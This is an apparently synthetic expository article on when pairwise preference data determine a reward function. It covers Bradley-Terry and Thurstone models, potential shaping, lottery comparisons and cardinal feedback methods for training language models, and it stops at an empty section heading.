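# Reward identifiability from preference data: when comparisons determine a reward function

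## What does it mean to recover a reward function from comparisons?

A reward function assigns a number to each option, or to each step of a task, with higher numbers for whatever someone wants more. Reward identifiability concerns how much an unlimited amount of a given kind of data can determine about that function. This matters in machine learning because nobody can write down the reward function for many tasks, so researchers ask people which of two options is better and fit a function to the answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this for simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long, fitted a reward function to the choices, and trained an agent to maximise it. Developers of large language models later applied the same method to comparisons of whole responses.

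A reader compares three draft summaries of an article, A, B and C, and always picks the better one. She picks A over B, B over C, and A over C. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 fit these answers, but so do 100, 2 and 1, and any other rewards that rank A above B and B above C. Asking her again would not narrow down the rewards, because she would give the same answers.

Now suppose the reader sometimes slips, and picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 88%. Under the most common model of such slips, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C still fit. Rewards of 100, 2 and 1 no longer do, because with a gap of 98, A would almost never lose to B. Some ambiguity remains, because 13, 12 and 11 have the same gaps as 3, 2 and 1 and so fit exactly as well.

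### Tasks, returns and answers

Options can be single things, like the summaries, or stretches of behaviour. Behaviour is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after each action), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ that reduces the weight of later rewards. A step is a triple (s, a, s′) of state, action and next state, and the reward function R assigns each step a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in each state.

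A trajectory is a complete sequence of steps from a starting state, and a segment is a finite piece of one. The return of a segment with n steps is

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, sₙ).

With γ = 0.5, two steps with rewards of 1 and 3 have a return of 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. Christiano and colleagues added up the rewards in each clip without discounting, which is equivalent to γ = 1.

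A preference model connects the reward function to the answers. The models in most of this literature have the form

P(a chosen over b) = F(r(a) − r(b)),

where the link function F never falls as the difference grows, and F(−x) = 1 − F(x), so that the chances of the two answers add up to one. For sequences, the return takes the place of r. Noise-free comparisons are the case where F jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, with ½ for a tie. In the Bradley–Terry model, which many authors call Boltzmann-rational choice, F is logistic:

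F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βx)).

The number β is the inverse temperature. An option whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5.

F is a modelling choice that people sometimes adjust. Christiano and colleagues started from the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, then added a 10% chance that the human answers at random, reasoning that people make some errors however large the reward gap. This changes F to 0.05 + 0.9/(1 + e^(−x)), which never rises above 0.95.

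### Unlimited data, and what it leaves open

Identifiability is defined in the infinite-data limit, an idealised case in which people answer every permitted comparison so often that the answer probabilities are known exactly. A reward function is identifiable if no other reward function yields the same probabilities. This almost never holds strictly, so reward functions are usually identifiable only up to an equivalence class, meaning that the data determine the reward function except for a stated set of changes.

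Estimation error is separate from non-identifiability because more data reduces it. If A beats B in 73 of 100 answers and β = 1, the best estimate of the reward gap is about 1, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.5. At 7,300 out of 10,000, the interval narrows to roughly 0.95 to 1.04. More answers would narrow it further, but they can't distinguish rewards of 1 and 0 from rewards of 101 and 100, because the gap is the same.

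Even with unlimited data, recovery can fail because no reward function fits the answers under the assumed model. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the answer probabilities, which comparison data encode however they arose, and ask when a Bradley–Terry model can represent them. It can when each option has a positive number h such that the odds of one option against another equal the ratio of their h's. Odds must therefore multiply along a chain. The slipping reader's odds are about 2.7 to 1 for A over B and again for B over C, which requires about 7.4 to 1 for A over C, or 88%. If she picked A over C only 60% of the time, no rewards for the three summaries would reproduce her answers under this model, and more data would only make the misfit clearer. Pukdee and colleagues separately analyze how quickly one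 can learn from finite samples. Most identifiability theorems avoid both problems by assuming that the preference model is correct and the data are unlimited.

### The data source as a function of the reward

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state identifiability theorems by treating the data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate in the limit of infinite data. For Bradley–Terry comparisons, f(R) is the full table of answer probabilities. If R* is the true reward function, a learning algorithm receives f(R*), and a reasonable one settles on some R′ with f(R′) = f(R*). Skalse and colleagues group together all reward functions that produce the same data and call the resulting set of groups the invariance partition of f. No amount of data from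 this source can distinguish between two members of a group.

The intended use can also be written as a function g, which takes a reward function and returns whatever someone wants from it, such as an optimal policy. The learned reward is good enough for this use if g returns the same result for every reward function in a group, however many the group contains.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that fails the test. An agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 0, or a risky one that gives either r_win or −10 with equal probability. If r_win is 11, the risky action has an expected reward of 0.5, so the agent should take it. If r_win is 9, the expected reward is −0.5, so the agent should take the safe action. In both cases, noise-free comparisons of single steps rank winning above safety and safety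 above losing, so the two reward functions belong to the same group even though their optimal actions differ.

The same test ranks data sources against each other. Skalse and colleagues write f ≤ g, and say that f is no more ambiguous than g, when any two reward functions that agree under f also agree under g. Here g can be a use or a second data source. Anything computable from f's output inherits all of f's ambiguity and may add more. For example, checking which Bradley–Terry probabilities exceed one half gives the noise-free answers, so Bradley–Terry comparisons are no more ambiguous than noise-free comparisons of the same pairs. Noise can reduce ambiguity because the error rate carries information about the size of the gap in reward. Some pairs of sources cannot be ordered this way, and Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either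 leaves alone.

The partition gives only a yes-or-no answer for each use. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) also measure the size of a group by its diameter. Given some distance between reward functions, the diameter is the largest distance between any two members of the group (strictly, the least upper bound). A group can hold infinitely many reward functions and still have diameter zero if the chosen distance ignores their differences.

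Applied work now commonly takes this view. *UBP2* (2026), which presents a planning method for learning from preferences, treats the true reward only as a latent utility behind the answers, and its learning procedure is designed to find a proxy in the same equivalence class.

### Changes that data can miss

The reward functions that produce the same data are too many to list, so the theorems describe the changes that turn one into another. The same few changes recur across these theorems. A data source determines the reward function up to a set of changes if two reward functions produce the same data exactly when some change in the set turns one into the other.

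| Change | New reward | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | r + c | differences between single options |
| Positive scaling | c·r, with c > 0 | order of options, returns and policies; ratios between gaps |
| Increasing transformation | h(r), with h strictly increasing | order of single options |
| Potential shaping | R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | order of policies |
| Redistribution over next states | any R′ with the same average over next states for each state and action | expected return of every policy |
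| Masking of impossible steps | any values at all on steps that cannot occur | return of every possible trajectory |

An increasing transformation of the rewards preserves the ranking of single options but can change the ranking of sequences. Suppose each step has a reward of 0, 2 or 3, without discounting. Two steps of 2 total 4, while a 3 followed by a 0 totals 3, so the first sequence ranks higher. Squaring every reward keeps the steps in order, but the totals become 8 and 9, so the second sequence now ranks higher. Skalse and colleagues use a restricted version of the transformation for steps, which must also map zero to zero.

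Redistribution is possible because a reward can depend on the state a step leads to. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 2 and 2, so every policy has the same expected return under both. Masking impossible steps is a special case, since those steps have no weight in the average.

Potential shaping needs more explanation. Φ is any function that attaches a number to each state, and it must be zero at terminal states, where the task has ended. The change looks drastic at the level of single steps, but most of it cancels along a sequence. Over three steps the added terms are

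[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For n steps the same cancellation gives

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

In the earlier two-step example, the rewards were 1 and 3, with γ = 0.5. If the three states have potentials of 4, 2 and 8, the new rewards are 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 4 = −2 and 3 + 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 5, so the first step's reward changes from positive to negative. The new return is −2 + 0.5 × 5 = 0.5, which equals the original return of 2.5 plus the discounted final potential, 0.25 × 8, minus the initial potential, 4.

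On an infinite trajectory with γ below 1, the end term goes to zero, so G′ = G − Φ(s₀). As *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out, a policy does not affect the starting state, so subtracting Φ(s₀) changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and preserves their order. The order of segments can change, because the end term remains and two segments may end in different states.

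Adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, so it cannot change which policy is better in a discounted task that never ends. In a task with terminal states, Φ has to be zero at those states, so the equivalence fails and the shift can change the best policy. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world that gives a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches a goal. If 2 is added to every step, the agent receives 1 for each step it stays away, so the best policy now avoids the goal. The change does not affect comparisons between segments of equal length, because both returns rise by the same amount. Christiano and colleagues set the undetermined constant by convention, rescaling the learned rewards to zero mean and a fixed standard deviation.

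### Three things "recovery" can mean

The most demanding aim is to recover the reward values themselves, perhaps up to a constant. Potential shaping prevents this, since it can turn a gain into a loss on any particular step. Anyone who wants to see what the learned function rewards, or to use it in a different environment, needs these values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) argues that, for rewards learned from behaviour, comparing policies requires exact recovery only if the transitions or discount factor change.

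A weaker aim is to recover only how the reward function ranks all policies by expected return. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, for a fixed task, two reward functions give the same ranking if and only if some combination of potential shaping, redistribution of reward over next states and positive scaling turns one into the other.

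The weakest of the three is to recover only the optimal policies. If three policies have expected returns of 10, 5 and 0, a reward function that gives them 10, 0 and 5 is good enough, because the best policy is the same. Skalse and colleagues characterise the permitted changes through a function Ψ on states, which serves as a new value function. Under the new reward, each action's expected reward plus the discounted Ψ of the next state must equal Ψ of the current state if the action was optimal before, and be lower otherwise. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so the rewards of suboptimal actions can vary widely. They also note that recovering the optimal policies may not be enough, because practical training often stops short of the best policy, and then the order of the others matters.

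Recovering the values exactly, the first aim, guarantees the other two, but recovering them only up to a constant does not, as the grid world shows. Papers differ in which aim they mean by "identifiable". *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) calls the Bradley–Terry reward identifiable up to an additive constant, which is a claim about values. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if infinite, exhaustive comparisons of segments of a given length always lead to a reward function with the same set of optimal policies as the true one. By that standard, the Bradley–Terry model over summed rewards is not identifiable in tasks where trajectories can differ in length, because the undetermined constant can change which policies are optimal.

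Another difference is that Skalse and colleagues take the discount factor as given, while Knox and colleagues require the comparisons to determine it along with the reward. Comparisons of single steps cannot determine the discount factor, because the first reward in a return is not discounted.

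## What do noise-free comparisons determine?

Suppose someone compares every pair in a finite set of separate options and never makes a mistake. The answers give only the order of the options, including ties, so they determine the reward function r only up to a strictly increasing transformation. If h is strictly increasing, then h(r(a)) exceeds h(r(b)) exactly when r(a) exceeds r(b), so r and h(r) produce the same answers.

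Conversely, suppose that r and r′ produce the same answers. Let v₁ < v₂ < … < vₖ be the distinct values of r. Options that share a value vᵢ tie under r, so they also tie under r′ and share a value wᵢ there. Options with a higher v win their comparisons under both rewards, so w₁ < w₂ < … < wₖ. Let h map each vᵢ to wᵢ, with straight lines between these points and slope 1 beyond both ends. Then h is strictly increasing and r′ = h(r).

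Noise-free comparisons determine only how the options rank, so rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 5 are interchangeable with 10, 11, 11 and 400. Any reward function that fits the comparisons can be used to pick the best option from a menu, because they all give the same option the highest reward. But they can lead to different choices when the decision depends on adding or averaging rewards.

### Two tasks where the order is not enough

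The gamble from Knox and colleagues is the simplest case. The safe action gives 0, the risky one gives r_win or −10 with equal chance, and the agent earns nothing afterwards. Changing r_win from 11 to 9 changes the best action from risky to safe but leaves every answer the same, because h can fix −10 and 0 and map 11 to 9. A learner that settles on 9 when the truth is 11 loses only 0.5 by playing safe, but the loss has no upper bound. If the true r_win is 1,000, 9 still fits every answer, and playing safe loses 495.

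The people in this example compare outcomes, but the agent has to choose between actions, each of which may lead to several outcomes. Knox and colleagues propose a different preference model, in which people judge the quality of decisions. Noise-free answers under that model do determine the optimal policies.

The same failure can occur without chance. In a second task from Knox and colleagues, every action has a certain result, and people compare only single steps. The agent can end the task at once by taking a failing step, or it can move to a neighbouring state and end the task from there. Suppose the failing step has a reward of −2 and every other step has a reward of −0.5. The two-step route totals −1, so the agent should take it. If every other step has a reward of −1.5 instead, the two-step route totals −3, and the agent should fail immediately. In both versions the failing step is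 worse than the other steps, which all tie, so people's comparisons are the same.

Two-step segments would distinguish these two versions, but for any fixed segment length n, Knox and colleagues show how to build two versions that n-step segments can't distinguish. They put n states on the long way out, so that it takes n + 1 steps, and make the penalty for each of those steps slightly more than 1/(n + 1) of the failing step's penalty in one version and slightly less in the other. For n = 2, suppose the failing step has a penalty of 3. If ordinary steps have a penalty of 0.9, the long way's total is 2.7 and it is worth taking. If they have a penalty of 1.1, the total is 3.3 and it isn't. No two-step segment contains all three steps of the long way, and the order of the two-step segments is the same in both versions.

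### Sums and features

In both tasks, the agent's decision depends on a sum or an average that never appears in a comparison. Comparisons that include sums can provide cardinal information even without noise.

Suppose people compare undiscounted segments of different lengths, and the agent can repeat a step any number of times. If two steps of kind A tie with three of kind B, their per-step rewards a and b satisfy 2a = 3b, so a is 1.5 times b. Rewards of 3 and 2 fit this tie, and so do 30 and 20. Rewards of 4 and 2 do not, because the A segment would total 8 and the B segment 6.

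Exact ties are rare, but strict preferences also constrain the ratio between rewards. If steps A and B have positive rewards a and b, and m steps of A are preferred to n steps of B, then a/b is greater than n/m. If the true ratio is √2, about 1.414, comparisons with up to five repeats of each step place it between 4/3 and 3/2, and comparisons with up to twelve place it between 7/5 and 10/7. With no limit on length, the ratio can be compared with every positive fraction, which determines it exactly. Segments of equal length can determine only the ratios between differences in reward, because a constant added to every step cancels out.

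Suppose instead that the reward is linear in known features, so r(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of measurements of option x and w is an unknown list of weights. A noise-free comparison of x and y gives the sign of w·(φ(x) − φ(y)). If people can compare options whose feature differences point in every direction, their answers determine w up to positive scaling.

To prove this, let w and w′ be non-zero weight vectors that point in different directions, and scale both to length 1, which changes no answer. Consider a comparison whose feature difference points along d = w − w′. Then w·d = 1 − w·w′ is positive and w′·d = w·w′ − 1 is negative, so the two vectors give opposite answers and the data rule out one of them. A zero weight vector is easy to recognise because it makes every comparison a tie.

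For example, suppose a reader judges summaries by accuracy, with a weight of 3, and brevity, with a weight of 2. She is indifferent between a summary and another that is two points more accurate and three points less brief. A finite set of summaries may not include a pair with exactly that trade-off. If she would give up one point of brevity for a point of accuracy, but not two points of brevity, her choices show only that the ratio of the accuracy weight to the brevity weight is between 1 and 2.

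The extra information comes from the assumed structure. An increasing transformation of a linear function is usually not linear, so assuming linearity excludes most of the alternatives before anyone answers a question. If the reader's real reward is not linear in these features, there may be no weights that fit her answers, or the weights that fit may give wrong predictions for other summaries.

### How much sums can reveal in a given task

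Skalse and colleagues ask what noise-free comparisons reveal when people compare every segment that can occur in a task, whatever its length, with a known discount factor. Their Theorem 3.10 gives two bounds on the remaining ambiguity:

- In every task, the order of segments stays the same under positive scaling of the reward and under any change to impossible steps.
- In no task does the order stay the same under any other change, except increasing transformations of the step rewards that map zero to zero (possibly combined with changes to impossible steps).

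Comparisons can't detect positive scaling because it multiplies every return by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged. Two kinds of comparison limit which other changes to the reward can go undetected. A single step counts as a segment, so the data include the order of the steps' rewards. An empty segment has a return of zero, so comparing a step with it shows whether the step's reward is positive, negative or zero.

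Some tasks reach each bound. Skalse and colleagues describe a task with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives a return of 1 + γ, which ties with taking the second action once. Any reward function that preserves this tie must keep the ratio between the two rewards, so the comparisons determine the reward function up to positive scaling.

Their example for the other bound has one step with a positive reward, which leads to a state where the agent earns nothing forever. Any positive value for that step gives the same order, but changing the only non-zero reward amounts to scaling, so the example doesn't show that the two bounds differ. The gamble does show this. Each of its steps with a non-zero reward can happen only once, so segments have returns of −10, 0 or r_win, and no segment contains more than one non-zero reward. Every increasing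 transformation that maps zero to zero therefore preserves the order, including the change in r_win from 11 to 9, which changes the best action.

People might instead compare only complete trajectories from the starting states. Potential shaping lowers each return by Φ(s₀), so it doesn't change the order of the trajectories if Φ has the same value in every starting state. In Theorem 3.11, Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of shaping, positive scaling, and any change to steps that the agent can never reach all preserve the noise-free order of complete trajectories. The theorem gives only a minimum amount of ambiguity, and some tasks have more. In the gamble, the trajectories have returns of −10, 0 and 11. Returns of −10, 0 and 9 would give the same order, but no scaling or shift turns the first set into the second. Skalse and colleagues leave the exact set of undetectable changes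 as an open problem.

This ambiguity is harmless in a deterministic task if the aim is to find an optimal policy. A fixed choice of actions then produces one trajectory from each starting state, so the ranking of the trajectories is enough to identify the best one. When actions have uncertain results, a policy produces a mixture of trajectories, and ranking the individual trajectories may not determine which mixture is better.

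### Comparing lotteries

A natural remedy is to let people compare mixtures directly. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, offered as one option. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences over lotteries can determine much more than preferences over the outcomes. Their theorem, in its modern form, requires four conditions:

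- Completeness: the person can rank any two lotteries, possibly as a tie.
- Transitivity: if she ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, she ranks L at least as high as N.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers.

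A person who meets these conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on the outcomes. This ranking determines the function up to positive scaling and a constant shift.

The argument for uniqueness is short. Unless all outcomes tie, we can fix the scale and shift by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome B in between, there is a probability p at which the person is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The expected utility of that lottery is p, so B must have utility p. Repeating this for every outcome determines the whole function.

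The person is indifferent between playing safe and taking the gamble with win probability p when p·r_win − 10(1 − p) = 0, or p = 10/(r_win + 10). This is about 48% if r_win is 11 and 53% if it is 9, so one question about a lottery with even odds tells the two apart. The answers are still noise-free choices between two options, but they are more informative because the options now have probabilities attached.

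Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem to lotteries over complete trajectories, with the return as the utility. They prove that noise-free preferences over these lotteries determine the reward function up to positive scaling, potential shaping where Φ has the same value in every starting state, and changes to unreachable steps (Theorem 3.12). This result is exact, unlike Theorem 3.11.

A constant shift of all returns amounts to potential shaping of the step rewards. Suppose G − G′ = k for every complete trajectory from a starting state. For any reachable state s, let Φ(s) be the return from s onward under R minus the return under R′. This difference is the same for every continuation from s, because trajectories that share a beginning and split at s have the same total difference, k. The reward of a step from s to s′ is the return from s minus γ times the return from s′. Writing this equation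 for both rewards and subtracting gives R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping with Φ = k in the starting states.

A policy is itself a lottery over trajectories, so these data determine the ranking of all policies and therefore the optimal ones.

### Trade-offs between prompts

People who rate language models usually compare two responses to the same prompt. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that such data cannot always identify the best model, even if only one person's preferences count. They assume that the sets of prompts and responses are finite, that the developer's preferences over whole models meet the four conditions above, and that training can produce only a restricted set of feasible models. Under these assumptions, no algorithm that receives only ordinal comparisons of responses can pick the developer's favourite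 for every feasible set and every possible preference (Theorem 4.1).

The proof needs only two feasible models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Suppose two developers rank the responses to each prompt the same way but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Both produce the same dataset, so the algorithm returns the same model to both, and one developer gets the model they consider worse. In the paper's example, model A fixes a medical error, an improvement worth 100, while model B improves the style of two other answers, each improvement worth 0.2. Model B wins on two of the three prompts, but model A is far better overall.

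Preferences over lotteries between responses to a single prompt would not solve this problem. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, they determine the rewards for each prompt only up to that prompt's own scale and shift. Only a judgement that involves more than one prompt can determine the relative scale between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum show that the developer's preferences over models fix the reward up to one common scale and a separate shift for each prompt. The shifts are harmless because a model cannot choose which prompts it receives.

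The restriction on feasible models also matters. If training could choose the response to each prompt separately, it could give the best response every time, and knowing the order of responses would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum offer evidence that real training involves trade-offs. They followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The loss fell overall but rose on 27% of the examples, though this doesn't show how much people would mind the change.

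Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, put a number on how bad the result can be. They picture a pretrained model as a collection of "circuits", or ways of producing an answer, and treat further training as learning which circuit to use for which prompt. The model cannot recognise every prompt individually, so it has to treat many prompts alike. A small example of theirs has three prompts that the model cannot tell apart and three circuits. With some numbers filled in, the utilities could be:

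| Circuit | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

Circuit C is not the best on any prompt, but it has the highest total. If its three utilities were all 0.1, the order on each prompt would not change, but A would have the highest total.

Theorem 3.3 extends this to any pretrained model and any training algorithm, even one with access to unlimited noise-free comparisons of the circuits' answers to every prompt. If prompts far outnumber both the circuits and the model's internal representations, there is some utility function for which the best reachable model does better than the one the algorithm selects by a factor of order √m, where m is the number of circuits. This holds even if the utilities for each prompt lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Voting theorists call this factor distortion,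 and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) uses it for populations whose members disagree. Zhao and colleagues treat prompts as voters and circuits as candidates, so their result doesn't require people to disagree.

The proof splits the prompts into about √m groups that no reachable model can distinguish well. In each group, a different circuit ranks first and the rest follow in a fixed order. With 100 circuits there are 10 groups, and given these rankings, any algorithm must use at least one of the 10 top-ranked circuits at most a tenth of the time. Utilities consistent with all the rankings can be almost 1 for this circuit and almost 0 for the others in the group where it ranks first, and about 0.01 for every circuit in the other groups.

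Up to small corrections, always using the neglected circuit gives an average utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The algorithm gets at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, about a sixth as much. This is a worst case built around the algorithm's own choice, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't predict how much utility ordinary training would lose.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that backtracking, where a model stops to correct its own reasoning, resembles circuit C because it is a cautious behavior that helps overall but often loses single comparisons. For 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a language model acting as the annotator, chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs. The experiment shows how backtracking can lose when both answers are correct, but it used no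 human annotators and did not measure how much training on these choices would harm performance.

### Collecting cardinal feedback

Both papers recommend asking people for more than a ranking. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that adding cardinal judgements to the rankings can keep distortion below a constant, even when the number of judgements grows only as log²m. People could supply these judgements by flagging especially poor responses or saying how strongly they prefer one response to another. Where success is nearly all-or-nothing, annotators could also call a tie unless one response is much better.

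Whitfill and Slocum ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. Money provides a common scale across prompts, which comparisons within each prompt lack. Their Theorem 4.2 shows that, with enough such data, fitting rewards to the stated amounts and maximising the average reward always selects the most preferred feasible model. The theorem assumes that the amounts are accurate and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person.

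Whitfill and Slocum collected hypothetical payment amounts from five annotators for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, and divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. The annotators reported that stating an amount took about 6–10% longer than only choosing a response. Whitfill and Slocum then compared DPO with a cardinal version, CDPO, which fits the amounts instead of the choices.

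The most direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.29%. This is the only experiment that checks the choice of model against annotators' own preferences between models, although they had also priced the individual differences, which may have influenced their overall verdict.

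In a simulation where an existing reward model supplied exact reward gaps, CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO. Training on the amounts people stated gave smaller gains. CDPO produced the preferred response about as often as DPO (51.6% against 51.1%), but did better when pairs were weighted by those amounts (56.7% against 52.8%). On the Arena-Hard benchmark, CDPO had a 5.9% win rate against GPT-4, compared with 3.8% for DPO. CDPO did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style, as expected if it trades small improvements for larger ones.

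Graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better" are an alternative that is easier to collect. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) presents a method for training reward models on these grades. It learns its parameters from the data, whereas earlier methods set margins by hand, and the paper reports equal or better results on several benchmarks. If annotators apply the same standard to every prompt, grades can show that fixing the medical error matters more than one improvement in style, but not whether it matters more than two or twenty, because the grades have no fixed ratio to each other.

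## How can noisy answers reveal more than perfect ones?

People can also give cardinal information without stating an amount or a grade. If the preference model is known, their error rate is enough to work out the size of each gap in reward.

Let p be the probability that someone chooses a over b, so that p = F(r(a) − r(b)), and suppose the link function F is known and strictly increasing. Different gaps then give different probabilities, so F has an inverse, and

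r(a) − r(b) = F⁻¹(p).

In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds p/(1 − p) equal e raised to the power β(r(a) − r(b)). Taking logarithms gives

r(a) − r(b) = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)).

Once every gap in reward is known, setting one option's reward to zero fixes all the others, so the answers determine the reward function up to a constant shift. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the same argument for the returns of complete sequences.

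This is enough to solve the earlier choice between a safe 0 and a gamble with even chances of r_win or −10. Suppose people compare the outcomes with β = 0.1, so they often make errors. They choose safety over losing 73.1% of the time, and winning over safety 75.0% of the time if r_win is 11 or 71.1% if it is 9. The risky action is best exactly when people choose winning over safety more often than safety over losing. This rule works for any strictly increasing link, even an unknown one. With noise-free answers, all these rates would be 100%.

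### Testing the link with a third comparison

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry reward gaps are log(7/3), or about 0.85, and log 4, or about 1.39, so the gap between A and C must be their sum, about 2.23. Equivalently, the odds multiply to 7/3 × 4 = 28/3, so A should beat C about 90.3% of the time.

A common alternative is the normal link, where F is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The same two win rates then give gaps of 0.52 and 0.84, which add up to 1.37, and A should beat C about 91.4% of the time. Comparing A with C therefore tests the assumed link.

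The test is weak, though, because the predictions are only 1.1 percentage points apart. Even if the 70% and 80% were exact, it would take about 3,000 comparisons of A with C for that difference to reach two standard errors. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) report in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the two links usually give very similar fits in practice. The two links also give similar rewards here, with the gap between B and C being 1.64 times the gap between A and B under the logistic link and 1.60 times under the normal one.

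The logistic and normal links disagree more about lopsided comparisons. If an option wins 99.9% of the time, its reward lead is 8.2 times the gap between A and B under the logistic link but only 5.9 times under the normal link. So the choice of link matters most for large gaps, where mistakes are too rare to provide much of a check on that choice.

### Where the two links come from

The normal link is the older of the two. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. He supposed that each specimen sets off a "discriminal process" in the observer that varies from one occasion to the next, so the better specimen sometimes seems worse. If the processes for specimens a and b produce independent, normally distributed values with means r(a) and r(b), each with standard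 deviation σ, the difference between the values has standard deviation σ√2. The probability that a seems better is then the normal link applied to (r(a) − r(b))/(σ√2).

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the logistic form for chess players in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. As Hamilton and colleagues recount, several people later derived it from general principles. The best-known derivation is by R. Duncan Luce, whose 1959 choice axiom also covers menus with more than two options. The axiom implies that removing options from a menu doesn't change the odds between those that remain.

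In the example, Luce's axiom gives A, B and C weights in the ratio 28 : 12 : 3. From a menu of all three, the reader would choose A 65% of the time, B 28% and C 7%. Without C, the weights of 28 and 12 give A the same 70% as before. The weights are unique up to a common factor. Each weight is e^(βr), so multiplying all the weights by the same number adds the same constant to every reward.

Luce's model also fits Thurstone's idea of a fluctuating process. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) notes that replacing Thurstone's normal distribution with a double-exponential one gives Luce's model. The two models therefore share an explanation of why people err and differ only in the noise distribution. This does not show that people actually err this way. Lang and colleagues call the Boltzmann-rational assumption false in practice but adopt it as an optimistic simplification.

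### The scale of the reward

β and the reward gap appear in the Bradley–Terry formula only as a product. A win rate of 70% means a gap of 0.85 if β is 1, and 0.42 if β is 2. If β is known, the answers fix the scale of the reward function. If it is unknown, multiplying every reward by a positive number and dividing β by the same number leaves every probability unchanged, so positive scaling remains free along with the constant shift. More comparisons can't separate the two. Knox and colleagues leave β out of most of their formulas for this reason.

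The normal link has the same ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* gives each response its own noise level, and shows that multiplying all the average rewards and standard deviations by the same positive number changes no preference probability. Thurstone accepted this in *The Measurement of Value*, where he called his law's unit of measurement "frankly subjective" but added that the law "provides formal checks of internal consistency", of which the third comparison is an example.

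An unknown scale doesn't affect which option or policy is best under the reward function alone, but it matters when someone weighs the reward against something else. Developers often train a language model to maximise its expected reward minus τ times its KL divergence from a reference model, which measures how far training has changed its behaviour. Doubling the rewards then has the same effect on the trained model as halving τ. Developers who choose τ by trial and error can therefore compensate for the unknown scale without knowing β.

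A more serious problem arises if β differs between comparisons. In an earlier example, fixing a medical error was worth 100 and improving the style of an answer was worth 0.2. With β = 1 for both, the better style wins 55% of the time and the medical fix almost always wins. We could therefore tell from comparisons within each prompt that the medical fix matters more, which we can't do with noise-free comparisons.

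But style may be easier to judge than medical correctness. Suppose annotators pick the better style 99% of the time and the correct medical answer equally often, with the medical errors coming from a few who lack the expertise. A Bradley–Terry model with a single β assigns both improvements the same reward gap of 4.6.

*Equally Often Noticed Differences* (Thurstone, 1927) gives an example with three specimens whose discriminal processes differ in spread. One gap between neighbouring specimens is 1.5 times the other, yet the better specimen wins 71% of the time in both pairs. Error rates measure a gap relative to the noise, so comparing gaps requires knowing how the noise differs between the pairs.

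### Which errors are informative

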